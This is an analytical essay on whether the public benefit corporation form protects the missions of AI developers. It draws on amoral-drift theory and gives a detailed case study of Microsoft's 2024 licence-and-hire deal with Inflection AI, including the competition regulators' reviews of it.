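The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in a 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They argued that shareholders have moral as well as financial interests, and that companies should serve both. They worried that the market would push companies towards profit even if most shareholders wanted something else.

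A takeover bid can succeed even when most of the shareholders who sell would prefer it to fail. Suppose an investor owns 100 shares in a company that keeps its pollution low, and a bidder who plans to scrap the pollution controls offers $5 a share above the market price. The investor would gladly give up the $500 premium to stop the pollution, but there is perhaps one chance in 10,000 that these 100 shares will decide the outcome. Refusing the offer would mean giving up $500 for that tiny chance, so the investor sells. Others reason the same way, and the bid succeeds.

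Managers foresee this and scrap the controls themselves to avoid losing the company to such a bidder. Hart and Zingales add that directors who believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value will scrap them even without the threat of a bid.

A PBC charter deals with that second cause directly by changing the duty. It helps less with the first. The board may lawfully refuse the bid, but shareholders who want the $5 can elect new directors.

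AI developers have mostly been private companies with few small investors, so the original account does not quite fit them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, adapts it. The chapter argues that the pressure comes mainly from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold a share in future profits.

An engineer paid only a salary wants a stable employer, because the salary won't double if the company's value does, but it will end if the company fails. Shares that could be worth millions make a risky strategy attractive to the same engineer. Start-ups pay in shares because they have little cash, and AI start-ups have to offer a lot because skilled researchers and computing power are scarce. OpenAI's valuation in employee share sales rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year.

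Superstakeholders also have more leverage than most investors. An investor unhappy with the board can sell, but the company keeps the money it raised. Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, and a cloud supplier can cut off access to its computers. The chapter uses this leverage to explain OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when a nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive and he returned after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. It concludes that PBC status would probably not have prevented this kind of drift.

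One repair the chapter considers is to award employees extra shares only if the company meets safety goals, but somebody would have to measure safety, and employees will not wait decades to find out whether a model was dangerous. Another is to raise money through special debt. One kind needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals. A second kind converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake. Both kinds need lenders who care about the goals, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few of them to finance an AI developer.

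Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, puts more weight on the need for capital, again with OpenAI as the example. Jones thinks that investors and a public mission can coexist for a while, but that if investors' money becomes scarce, "the lion will eat the lamb". Jones sees a problem when the mission can continue only on terms set by people who do not share it, but does not object to profit itself, since charities also need reserves and pay market prices for what they buy.

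The financing of MPower, a student lender, is a small example of such terms. Its two creditors raised their offer from $15 million to $20 million one day before its cash deadline, but its committee did not approve a deal until late March. The final agreement entitled the creditors to appoint seven directors between them, so they could choose many of the people who would balance stockholders' interests with the company's public benefit. MPower also needed written consent from both creditors before it could issue shares, borrow, merge, change its corporate documents, or hire or fire managers. Nothing in the ruling suggests that MPower stopped lending to students or gave up its benefit status.

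Defenders of the form have several answers to the drift argument. The Harvard chapter presents its account of OpenAI's crisis as speculation, and the case involved a nonprofit board whose members were remote from daily business. Employees' leverage can also support a company's purpose. Dorff expects a sincere company to recruit people who share its aims, and researchers who can walk out over a dismissed chief executive can also walk out over a cancelled safety programme. The main disagreement is whether they would do so with millions of dollars at stake.

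Dorff also points out that investors have not avoided PBCs. In 2021 he published a study of venture capital with James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, which he reads as evidence that sophisticated investors will fund them. This answers the worry that a public purpose makes it hard for a company to raise money, but not the criticism that investors accept the form because it requires so little of them. Brakman Reiser makes roughly that criticism when she says that a company attractive to investors will lack the features that would make its mission trustworthy.

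Once a PBC lists its shares, it faces the public markets that Hart and Zingales had in mind. James Park, as summarised by Dorff, found that most PBCs that had gone public in the previous few years were trading below their initial price. Two of them, the biotechnology company Zymergen and the indoor vegetable grower AppHarvest, went bankrupt within a few years of listing. About a quarter of the listed PBCs in Dorff's book had faced federal securities class actions, in which investors claim that a company misled them, and judges had allowed some of those cases to proceed. Park thinks that listed PBCs face the same pressure as other companies to meet investors' expectations, and that they may exaggerate their social results as well as their profits.

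These figures are weak evidence about purpose. If Dorff's list was close to the fifteen companies his publisher counted, a quarter of it is about four companies. A fair test would compare public benefit corporations with ordinary companies that went public in the same years, many of which may also have done badly. A low share price also doesn't show that a company neglected its public benefit, since the price could equally be low because the company spent money on that benefit.

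The well-known PBCs are not conclusive either. Veeva had been listed for more than seven years before it became a PBC, so its flotation does not show how investors receive the form. Warby Parker and Lemonade sell to the public, and a stated purpose may win them customers. That would give them a commercial reason to keep to it whatever the law required, so they are weak evidence of how a company that sells AI to other businesses would behave.

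Patrick Corrigan, another scholar Dorff discusses, compared the workforce disclosures of listed PBCs with those of similar ordinary companies. Disclosure was poor in both groups, but the PBCs did better on several topics, including employee engagement and the board's oversight of staffing. However, a company can report well on its workforce and still treat its employees no better than its rivals do.

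### A purpose with somebody behind it

Hart and Zingales thought that a founder who wanted to prevent drift would have to take power away from ordinary shareholders. They suggested several ways to do this, including protective charter clauses, shares with unequal votes, and boards protected from removal like those of a charitable foundation. People who want a controller over a PBC start from the same idea. Directors' legal duty leaves them free to protect the public benefit, and a controller can choose directors who want to do so.

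Marjorie Kelly, whose first book helped to inspire the B Corp movement, applied this to OpenAI when it announced that it would become a PBC. Kelly (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?*, welcomed the change as a firm step away from maximising investors' gains, but called the PBC model "not yet a complete enterprise design". She wanted the company to create unsellable "mission shares" with extra votes and give them to stewards chosen for their commitment to the purpose, who would also hold a majority of the board seats. Kelly cites the New York Times, whose two classes of shares let it trade publicly while protecting its mission.

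Research on the form alone supports the view that it is a weak commitment. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found that significant limitations in the statute's default rules undermine a company's promise to pursue its purpose. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon asked what value the statute still offers a company now that shareholders can abandon the form more easily.

There is also some evidence that control by a foundation can work. Foundations own large companies in several European countries, and the Harvard chapter cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen that found these companies relatively successful financially. Scholars also think they are more likely to resist pressure for short-term profit and preserve their founders' aims. The arrangement seems to work best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but think of themselves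 as the company's owners. These companies are evidence that drift is not inevitable, but few of them have probably ever needed new capital as fast as an AI developer does.

Most defenders of the PBC form could accept a controller. Dorff sees the statutes as a framework in which founders can try stronger arrangements by contract. The charter and the controller also depend on each other. If a trust elected the directors of an ordinary corporation, those directors would still owe their duties to the shareholders, who might sue them for following the trust's wishes. A PBC charter protects directors who put safety first.

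Dorff would object to making a controller compulsory, because nobody yet knows which arrangement works. Two weaknesses of controllers give his caution some support. First, someone has to watch the controller, and shareholders with the right to sue will complain far sooner about trustees who cost them money than about trustees who allow the release of a dangerous product. Second, a controller's votes give it no power over employees and suppliers. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority in November 2023, but most of the directors who used it soon lost their seats.

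### Whether companies should be trusted with the job at all

Each of these remedies leaves the decision with people inside the company or chosen by it. David Yosifon, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the PBC form increases their power. Yosifon (2026) starts from director primacy, the principle that the board, not the shareholders, decides how to run a company. As Dorff summarises the argument, a PBC's directors have even more freedom, because the statute lets them set the balance between profit and purpose and protects them from liability for how they set it. Yosifon expects some of them to take more risks. The results might be inventive and even more profitable, but directors could neglect the social purpose entirely without legal consequences.

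The extra freedom a PBC gives directors to take risks is a serious objection to using the form for AI. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation have narrow interests, but they can remove directors and sue them over money. A PBC loosens part of that control and gives none of it to the people an accident would harm. A state attorney general can sue a charity over its mission, but a Delaware PBC has no such public enforcer.

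Those who consider the form the wrong remedy argue that lawmakers should write rules for every developer instead of relying on corporate charters to produce good decisions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* comes close to this position at the end. It argues that if citizens believe AI is a serious threat, they should not leave the problem to "private ordering", meaning arrangements that companies make for themselves, because careful companies must compete for staff and money with careless ones. *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* is friendlier to stated purposes but reaches a compatible conclusion. It treats a stated purpose as a voluntary tool that helps investors, managers and employees pursue shared goals, not as a way to carry out public policy.

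Thomas Joo, who contributed to the same symposium, thinks the form may do harm. In Dorff's summary, Joo worries that PBCs give a false impression of reform. Directors of ordinary corporations may also conclude from the existence of a special form that the law forbids them to care about anything except profit. Because most companies remain ordinary corporations, responsible behaviour could decline overall.

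Hart and Zingales partly answer this objection. Governments cannot write perfect rules for every harm, and some harms are much cheaper to avoid than to repair. A power company can avoid burning coal more cheaply than anyone can remove the pollution afterwards. An AI developer's staff will often learn of a dangerous capability before any regulator does, and someone at the company has to decide promptly what to do.

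Dorff adds that regulators have often failed to protect the public because the industries they oversee gained too much influence over them. He argues that relying on regulation alone would mean giving up on improving companies just as the experiment begins. He does not claim that PBCs make regulation unnecessary, and neither did Suleyman, who wanted licences for the most advanced developers. The two remedies conflict only if companies use their benefit status to argue against binding rules, or if lawmakers become less vigilant because they see that status in a charter. Joo's worry about ordinary companies is also plausible, but none of these scholars measures either effect.

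### Where the positions part

Dorff and his critics agree that the duty is hard to enforce, and most of them agree about what the statutes mean. Much of their disagreement is about emphasis, but they also make different predictions about five situations.

1. **Do purposes survive the people who chose them?** Dorff's publisher says benefit status helps protect a mission "even when leadership changes". His own argument gives less reason for confidence, because a form that reinforces a sincere culture has little to reinforce once the sincere people have gone. The departure of Inflection's founders and most of its staff is a direct test.

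2. **What happens when the company needs capital?** Jones and the Harvard chapter expect investors and suppliers to get their way. Defenders expect that investors who bought shares in a PBC knew what they were buying and will tolerate some sacrifice. A company with plenty of cash cannot show who is right, because its board has not yet had to choose.

3. **Does a controller make the difference?** Kelly thinks a purpose needs one. The superstakeholder argument predicts that a controller will give way when employees or suppliers threaten to leave. The useful evidence comes from open disagreements, since trustees who always approve of management's plans may be either satisfied or powerless.

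4. **Can the purpose outlast an owner who has tired of it?** In Delaware a majority vote has been enough to drop it since 2020, so a founder with most of the votes can do so alone. Defenders can hope that the embarrassment of a public reversal will discourage this. The critics expect the embarrassment to be slight, and xAI's decision to give up its status bears on who is right.

5. **Does the form change what a company does?** Dorff would be content with companies that are 10% better. It is not enough to find a PBC that behaves well, because founders who already care about the public are more likely to choose the form. The comparison has to be with a similar developer that has no such purpose, or with the same company before and after it adopted one, and it has to concern decisions that cost money.

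## Inflection's purpose and the Microsoft deal of March 2024

Inflection AI's charter stated a public purpose, one of its founders had argued for such charters, and investors had put more than a billion dollars into the company. Two years after it was founded, nearly all its staff had left for Microsoft, though the purpose remained in its charter. Whether that purpose had bound anyone depends on how the deal worked and which parts needed the company's consent.

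### The company and its purpose

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Suleyman was chief executive, Simonyan was chief scientist, and Hoffman sat on the board. The fullest public account of Inflection comes from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated the Microsoft deal in 2024. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the founders described their start-up as an "AI-first consumer products company". The CMA left most of the sums of money and much of what the companies told investigators out of the published decision because it treated them as confidential.

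Suleyman had reasons besides governance for starting the company. In Fast Company's *Why DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman left Google*, he describes pressing Google to build a chatbot into its search engine. Google's executives feared for its advertising business, and its lawyers worried about competition law. He left in January 2022, convinced that people would soon deal with computers mainly by talking to them.

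The founders, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023), explained their choice of legal form in *An Inflection point*, a statement on the company's website. *An Inflection point* described the balancing duty almost in the words of the Delaware statute. Inflection's own public benefit was to develop technology that would "harness the power of AI to improve human well-being and productivity" while respecting individual freedoms, working for the common good, and making sure that its products widely benefited present and future generations.

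The quoted purpose does not mention safety, although the founders wrote elsewhere in the statement that a "safety-first approach" was needed at the time. It also does not require the company to stay independent, keep its researchers or hold back a dangerous model. Almost any useful AI product would fit it, including one that Microsoft sold. The founders themselves called the public benefit corporation form "a modest step in the right direction".

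Inflection released Pi, a free chatbot, in May 2023. Unlike most rival chatbots, which were general tools, Pi was meant to be a companion, and Inflection trained it to respond with what the company called emotional intelligence. Suleyman hoped it would become a "chief of staff for your life" that could plan a user's day and eventually act for them.

According to Fast Company's profile, the company raised $225 million in 2022 from investors including Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In June 2023 it raised another $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, and the chip maker Nvidia joined the investors. Microsoft had also invested and provided a line of credit. Suleyman told the magazine that Inflection had a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips that cost $1.2 billion and was then the largest of its kind in the world. He expected the company's next model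 to be ten times the size of GPT-4 by the following spring.

### Why its options narrowed

That cost nearly equaled the entire 2023 funding round. Inflection may not have paid it all at once, since it built the cluster with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. But a developer that spends on this scale needs either large revenues soon or another large funding round, and Inflection was giving away its only well-known product.

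Bloomberg's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025) describes Hoffman and Suleyman meeting in the autumn of 2023 to discuss the company's uncertain future. Pi had millions of monthly users by then, but its rivals had far more. The CMA later compared visits to 14 chatbot websites from the United Kingdom. In February 2024 Pi ranked tenth, with less than 5% of the visits, and was well behind the ninth. Its traffic barely grew between January and April, while that of many competitors grew a good deal. (These figures exclude visits through mobile apps, which Microsoft pointed out when it supplied them.)

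Pi's emotional intelligence also gave it little protection against competitors. The CMA found no objective way to measure it, and several competitors said that they weren't concentrating on it or that other chatbots had it too. Most of them knew little about Inflection. Inflection-2.5, the company's latest model at the time of the deal, did about as well as many rivals on standard tests and cost less to train than some of them. But Pi, a free chatbot, was hard to finance. Microsoft told the CMA that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to fund the next generation of models.

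In early 2024 Inflection's managers were also planning to supply models to companies, though internal documents treated this as secondary to the personal assistant. One potential customer had considered testing Inflection's model and concluded that rivals were improving faster. Another could not name anything that made the model stand out.

According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been courting Suleyman for several months, and Suleyman wanted to bring his staff with him.

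### How the deal worked

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. It did not buy Inflection. The CMA's decision describes five connected arrangements:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and almost all of them accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
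- Inflection granted Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.
- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the recruitment of the staff.
- Microsoft increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how the company could use the money.
- Some of the people who had moved would give Inflection engineering help for a transitional period.

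This is a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its founders and staff without buying the company. Each part does something a purchase would otherwise do. Hiring brings over the team's knowledge, which in a fast-moving field may be worth more than any existing model. The licence lets the team continue its work at the new employer without being sued by the old one for copying it. The waiver covers the risk that the start-up or its shareholders might sue over the recruitment. The licence fee gives the start-up cash that it can pass on to investors, who would have received the purchase price in a sale.

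Microsoft told the CMA that it did not buy the company because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. Others suspected that it wanted to avoid a merger review, which could also be true. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, could not imagine Microsoft buying Inflection without a regulatory challenge, because American officials were already examining its $13 billion partnership with OpenAI.

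### What Microsoft paid

The widely quoted total of $650 million first came from Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024), which relied on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Bloomberg also put the size of the staff at 70. The largest part of the total, a licence fee of $620 million, has better support, since Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reports that both companies confirmed it. Fast Company puts the payment for the waiver at $33 million, and DeepLearning.AI's article puts it at roughly $30 million.

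The higher estimate in Fast Company's headline comes from an unnamed source "with direct knowledge of the deal", who added the pay Microsoft had promised to Suleyman and the others. Neither company would disclose those pay packages. Another unnamed source, at Microsoft, said Suleyman's package depended partly on how much of Inflection he owned and included shares he would receive over ten years. If so, some of what he would have earned by selling Inflection may have reached him as salary and stock from Microsoft.

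Germany's competition authority, which examined the contracts, said only that the payment exceeded €400 million. The CMA included the line of credit in its total but withheld the amount. The estimates don't flatly contradict one another, because they count different things.

How much investors received is less clear. Fast Company's source said that first-round investors would get $1.50 for every dollar they had put in, and those from June 2023 would get $1.10. The magazine also saw an internal document that included a guarantee of $1.50 and a budget of $380 million for buying back shares. Repaying the $225 million raised in 2022 at $1.50 per dollar would cost about $338 million, so the budget appears to be for the early investors. Repaying the whole second round at $1.10 would cost $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft reportedly paid the company. According to DeepLearning.AI, Inflection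 would also use cash it already had. Even so, the published figures don't quite add up, and Inflection may have repaid some of the 2023 money on other terms or never received it as cash.

The sources also disagree about whether investors sold their shares or kept them. Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all investors would have "a good outcome today" and that he expected "good future upside", which suggests they kept a stake.

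Whatever the details, the return was modest for backers of a company recently valued at $4 billion, but it was large enough that they had little reason to oppose the deal.

### Who had to agree

In Delaware, the approval a transaction needs depends on its legal form. A merger or a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets requires approval by the board and then by holders of a majority of the stock, and this also applies to PBCs. No general rule gives shareholders a vote on a non-exclusive licence, and employees decide for themselves whether to take another job.

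| Step | Who must agree | What PBC status adds |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Board, then a majority of the stock | Directors must balance, and need not take the highest price |
| Sale of substantially all assets | Board, then a majority of the stock | Directors must balance |
| Non-exclusive licence | Board, or managers acting for it | Directors must balance |
| Company gives up its legal claims | Board, or managers acting for it | Directors must balance |
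| Shareholder gives up a personal claim | That shareholder | Nothing |
| Employee resigns and joins another firm | That employee | Nothing |

A shareholder might have argued that the licence amounted to a sale of substantially all of Inflection's assets. Delaware judges consider whether the assets are vital to the business and whether parting with them fundamentally affects the company's existence and purpose. The CMA's findings would support such an argument. It concluded that Microsoft had acquired the team, its know-how and access to all of Inflection's technology for building models and chatbots, along with some computing clusters. It also thought that rights to an AI model soon lose their value unless a skilled team keeps developing it.

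But Inflection still owned everything it had licensed and could license it again to anyone, as Microsoft stressed to the CMA. Employees are not a company's property, so their departure does not count as a sale. Delaware courts also generally respect the legal route a company chooses. In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963), the state's Supreme Court let a company sell its assets for the buyer's shares and then dissolve, although the result was the same as a merger and dissenting shareholders lost the rights a merger would have given them. A judge who took that approach would probably have treated Inflection's deal as a licence and a series of resignations.

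Contracts with investors can require more than the statute does. Start-up charters often treat an exclusive licence of substantially all of a company's technology as a sale, with the same vetoes and payments for preferred shareholders. A non-exclusive licence usually falls outside such a clause, which is another reason to use one.

Inflection's shareholders had a say at one point, because the waiver covered their claims as well as the company's. According to the CMA, Microsoft made the waiver a condition of its job offers. This gave investors a real chance to refuse, but they were deciding whether to waive their own legal rights. Microsoft did not need a signature from anyone who separately represented the public benefit.

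### Whether anyone did the balancing

The balancing duty applied to every decision Inflection's directors made for the company, including the licence, the waiver and the payments to investors. It did not apply to Suleyman's choice to take a job at Microsoft, or to any engineer's choice to follow him, because directors owe the duty only when they manage the company.

A PBC board's freedom to turn down the highest bidder was of little use here, because it matters only when control of a company is for sale. Microsoft did not buy a controlling stake in Inflection, so even an ordinary corporation's board would have had wide discretion over this deal.

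The directors could probably have defended the decision on its merits. They might have reasoned that Microsoft could bring the team's work to far more people than Pi had reached, that Inflection would survive with a new business, and that staff and investors would both do well. Inflection's purpose was broad enough to cover all of these reasons. The directors could also have argued against the deal, because it moved the team from a company legally required to weigh the public benefit to one with no such duty, and left one fewer independent developer. A board that considered both arguments and approved the deal would have complied with the law.

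No public document records Inflection's directors discussing the public benefit before the deal, and the dates in the CMA's decision leave little time for a long discussion. Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March, Microsoft's board received papers on 12 March, and Inflection's board met on 13 March to discuss "Project Infinity", apparently the code name for the deal. The announcement came six days later. Directors may well have discussed the public benefit at that meeting or before it, but the slides from the meeting are confidential.

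The CMA's published account of Inflection's reasons concerns people and business. A person whose name the CMA withheld said that the company had considered serving business customers, that Suleyman wanted something else, which is redacted, and that Inflection then decided the deal was right. The CMA also heard that the move let the team pursue "their personal ambitions" in consumer AI with Microsoft's resources. The account does not mention balancing, but competition officials had no reason to ask about it, so the omission proves little.

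The benefit report required every two years would not have made the reasoning public. If Inflection was a PBC from its founding in March 2022, its first report was due around the time of the deal, but only the investors who were about to be repaid were entitled to see it.

Those investors were also the only people who could have sued over a failure to balance, and at a valuation of $4 billion the 2% threshold came to about $80 million of stock. Such a plaintiff might have had a better case than the shareholders of the student lender MPower, because the safe harbour covers only directors without a personal stake. Hoffman sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft, as Robison pointed out on the day of the announcement. Suleyman, if he was a director, was about to accept a large pay package from Microsoft. Whether Inflection left the decision to unconflicted directors is not public.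 If it didn't, a judge could have examined the fairness of the deal closely. But shareholders of an ordinary corporation could have brought the same conflict-of-interest case just as easily.

Inflection's board had some bargaining power that it could have used for the public benefit. Microsoft wanted a licence and would not make the job offers without the waiver. Besides money, the directors could have asked Microsoft to promise that the team's models would go through outside safety tests, or that it would honour Inflection's limits on what its chatbot could do. Their bargaining power was limited because California, where Inflection had its headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Still, Microsoft thought the protection was worth about $33 million. None of the published terms concerns safety or the public benefit, and a founder who cared about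 both was among those leaving.

### What the competition authorities examined

Competition officials in Europe looked at the substance of the deal, not just its legal form. British law lets the CMA review a transaction when two "enterprises" come under common control, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities. Microsoft argued that it had not acquired an enterprise, but had only hired people and taken a licence. It said that employees had resigned and accepted offers individually, that the deal did not require a minimum number of them to join, and that Inflection had kept Pi and its technology.

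The CMA disagreed. It found that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring the same number of engineers on the open market, because the team arrived with established projects, shared knowledge and habits of working together, and could carry on developing consumer AI immediately. The CMA thought that the team would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

The CMA then had to decide whether the merger harmed competition. It counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft could influence OpenAI. This brought the combined share of British chatbot visits to between 60% and 70%, nearly all of it from ChatGPT. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Pi added very little to that share and its rivals were not very worried about it.

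The European Commission reached the same view of the deal but could not act on it. On 18 September it said the deal included everything necessary to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots to Microsoft (European Commission, 2024). Inflection's sales were too small for an ordinary EU review, so the Commission had invited member states to refer the case, and seven had done so. But on 3 September the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. All seven then withdrew their requests. The Dutch authority, ACM, said the deal fell below its national thresholds and it had no power to review smaller acquisitions.

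German merger law has a threshold based on the price of a deal, which is useful when the target has little revenue. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (29 November 2024) called the transaction a "de facto takeover". The price was high enough for a review, but Pi had too few German users for the deal to qualify. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* notes that the Bundeskartellamt had not previously thought it could review deals of this kind, so the finding may matter more for later ones.

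In the United States, newspapers reported in June 2024 that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into whether Microsoft had arranged the deal to avoid a review. The agency had announced no finding by the time the German inquiry closed. DeepLearning.AI's article points out that a deal in which the buyer formally acquires no assets is not automatically submitted to American regulators in advance.

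None of the three European authorities' published documents mentions that Inflection was a PBC. The CMA's web page for the case, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), invited comments on "any competition or public interest issues", but the decision that followed is entirely about competition, as the authorities' statutes require. This leaves an odd gap, because the officials who concluded that Microsoft had in substance taken over Inflection had no duty to consider its purpose, while the law that protects that purpose did not treat the deal as a takeover.

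### The same deal at ordinary corporations

Amazon and Google made similar deals with start-ups over the next sixteen months. In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive and many of the staff of Adept, which was developing AI agents. In August it hired the founders of Covariant, a maker of software for warehouse robots, and about a quarter of its employees. That month Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, along with some of its researchers. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive of Windsurf, which made programming tools. Each deal also included a licence to the start-up's technology. Press reports put Google's payments at about $2.7 billion for Character.AI and $2.4 billion for Windsurf.

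None of the four start-ups is known to have been a PBC, so they offer a rough comparison. If the charter purpose had mattered at Inflection, one might expect a visible difference, such as a condition on how the buyer could use the technology, a shareholder vote on the purpose, or a larger group of employees who stayed to pursue it. The published terms contain none of these. If anything, Inflection lost a larger share of its staff than most, since Character.AI and Covariant kept the majority of theirs.

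Five deals are too few to show much. The start-ups differed in size, product and finances, and confidential terms might contain promises that outsiders cannot see. PBC status may also have discouraged some other company from making such a deal at all, which a comparison of completed deals would not show. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that benefit status changes the structure of a licence-and-hire deal. These deals are popular because skilled staff can leave, investors want their money back, and buyers prefer to avoid a merger, and those reasons apply whatever is in the start-up's charter.

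Another legal form might not have prevented this. During OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, Nadella offered to hire its dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, and any staff who wished to follow. Robison describes this as the same manoeuvre, and says it was not completed only because Altman got his job back. The nonprofit's control of OpenAI would not have stopped the staff from leaving.

### Whether a failing business is a fair test

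A defender of PBCs can answer that no legal form saves a company whose product isn't selling. If Inflection was going to run out of money, its directors had to choose between a deal with Microsoft and a slower decline. On this view, the episode shows only that consumer chatbots were a difficult business in 2024, and it is not a fair test of the PBC form.

The CMA's findings support part of this. Pi was small and had stopped gaining ground, rivals could copy its best features, and businesses showed little demand for the alternative. There is also no evidence that investors forced the company to give up safety for profit, the danger the public benefit form is meant to guard against. Most investors had hoped for a far larger return than they received.

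"Failing" may be too strong a word. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion only nine months earlier, and its newest model was competitive. Companies in a merger case can argue that the target would have left the market anyway, which makes the merger look less harmful. The CMA recorded that it had received no submission or evidence for any alternative to the conditions before the deal, so neither company made that argument. This is only weak evidence that Inflection could have carried on, because Microsoft had the simpler defence that Pi barely competed with anything, and a start-up looking for new customers would not want to announce that it had been near collapse.

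The reply also weakens the case for the legal form. Suleyman's argument depends on a company keeping to its purpose when that becomes expensive, which for a developer is often when money is short. A legal form that matters only while a company prospers would protect the public when it least needs protection. Frontier developers spend so heavily that many could end up in Inflection's position after one disappointing model.

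Inflection's case is arguably poor evidence of whether PBC directors will resist investors who want more profit, because no such conflict appears to have taken place. It is good evidence that a company's public purpose can't keep people from leaving. This follows almost directly from the law, since a charter binds the company and its directors, but Suleyman and everyone he had hired were free to leave.

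A founder who wanted more than this would have to write it into other documents. The charter could require a controller's consent before the company licensed its main models or gave up claims over the loss of its staff. Share agreements could reduce researchers' awards if they left together for a competitor, as far as employment law allowed. At Inflection, a trustee with a veto over the waiver could have asked Microsoft for commitments before signing. But the trustee could not have made anyone stay, and a buyer willing to risk a lawsuit might have hired the team anyway.

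## Inflection and its founders after the deal

Inflection kept its name, its chatbot and its legal purpose after March 2024, but lost nearly everyone who had built the business. Reid Hoffman, who stayed on the board, recruited Sean White as chief executive. White, a computer scientist, had led research and development at Mozilla. He told Observer in *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026) that most of his conversations about the job were with Hoffman, and that "Mustafa left cleanly".

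### The company that stayed behind

White first turned the company towards business customers. In August 2024 Inflection limited how much people could use Pi. According to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024), the company had until very recently considered phasing out the consumer version, but White no longer thought that was necessary. By then Inflection had fewer employees than at the start of the year, when it had 50 to 70.

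In October 2024 Inflection opened its model to outside developers through an API. Suleyman had previously defended not offering one on safety grounds, telling 80,000 Hours in 2023 that Inflection was "trying not to contribute to the harms". The first developers to get access had joined a waiting list in March 2024, the month he left.

The reversal probably did little damage, since other companies were already selling access to capable models. But it shows that much of Inflection's caution had been its founder's preference. The charter's purpose did not stop the new managers from lifting the restriction, and they could even have cited it in favour of selling tools to businesses, because it includes improving human productivity.

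The company also described itself differently. In the press release about the API, Inflection AI wrote that White had "refounded" it to unlock "the full potential of enterprise intelligence". The profile at the end of the release did not mention the company's public benefit. A company can change its advertised mission without a vote, because that mission is separate from the purpose in its charter. A few months later, Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) described a firm more interested in practical business uses and less in "chasing superintelligence".

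By July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) was again calling itself a PBC whose mission was to "harness the power of AI to improve human well-being and productivity", the words its founders had used in 2023. It did so while announcing a renewed push into consumer products. Pi gained better voice and memory, along with reminders, to-do lists and shopping tools. A new experiment, Pi Journeys, was meant to help people through changes such as becoming a parent or caring for an ageing relative.

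Inflection is now much less ambitious than when it was renting 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Observer reports that it has roughly 60 staff and has raised no new funding. White told the magazine that he talks to Pi on his drive to work but uses Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for much of his business work, such as slides and spreadsheets.

Some of Inflection's recent work bears on safety. *Alice helps train NVIDIA Nemotron models for safety* (Sugue, 2026) describes a project with Alice, an AI security company, to train Nvidia's openly available models against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unhealthy attachment. Suleyman worried in 2023 about how persuasive a personal AI might be and what sorts of conversations people would have with it, so the company is still working on a problem he raised. A business selling an emotionally intelligent chatbot would also have commercial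 reasons to work on it, whatever its charter required.

The July 2026 announcement gave no figure for Pi's users, so it is hard to tell how many stayed after the deal. No published benefit report from Inflection has been found either. If the company has been a PBC since March 2022, its second report to shareholders was due by about March 2026, and it may well have delivered one privately. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, wrote that PBC status added a dimension of "self-criticism" to Inflection, but outsiders have not seen any. The first report from Inflection AI Labs, the company's new research arm, studied consumers' habits and found that the average user tries about three AI tools a week.

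Ann Lipton, a professor at Tulane Law School, told ThePrint that the only reason to choose the public benefit corporation form is the declaration it makes to the public, and that it "doesn't actually have any real enforcement power behind it". On that view, the declaration's absence from Inflection's 2024 company profile is a small but awkward omission, because customers and journalists would look for it there.

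### Suleyman's aims before and after the move

In 2023 Suleyman told 80,000 Hours, "We're not an AGI company; we're not trying to build a superintelligence." He said Inflection was building a personal AI and was not working on autonomy or recursive self-improvement. His reasons were partly caution and partly commercial, since he had chosen a product that could succeed without those capabilities. The restraint therefore depended partly on Inflection's business plan, and after March 2024 he was running a different business.

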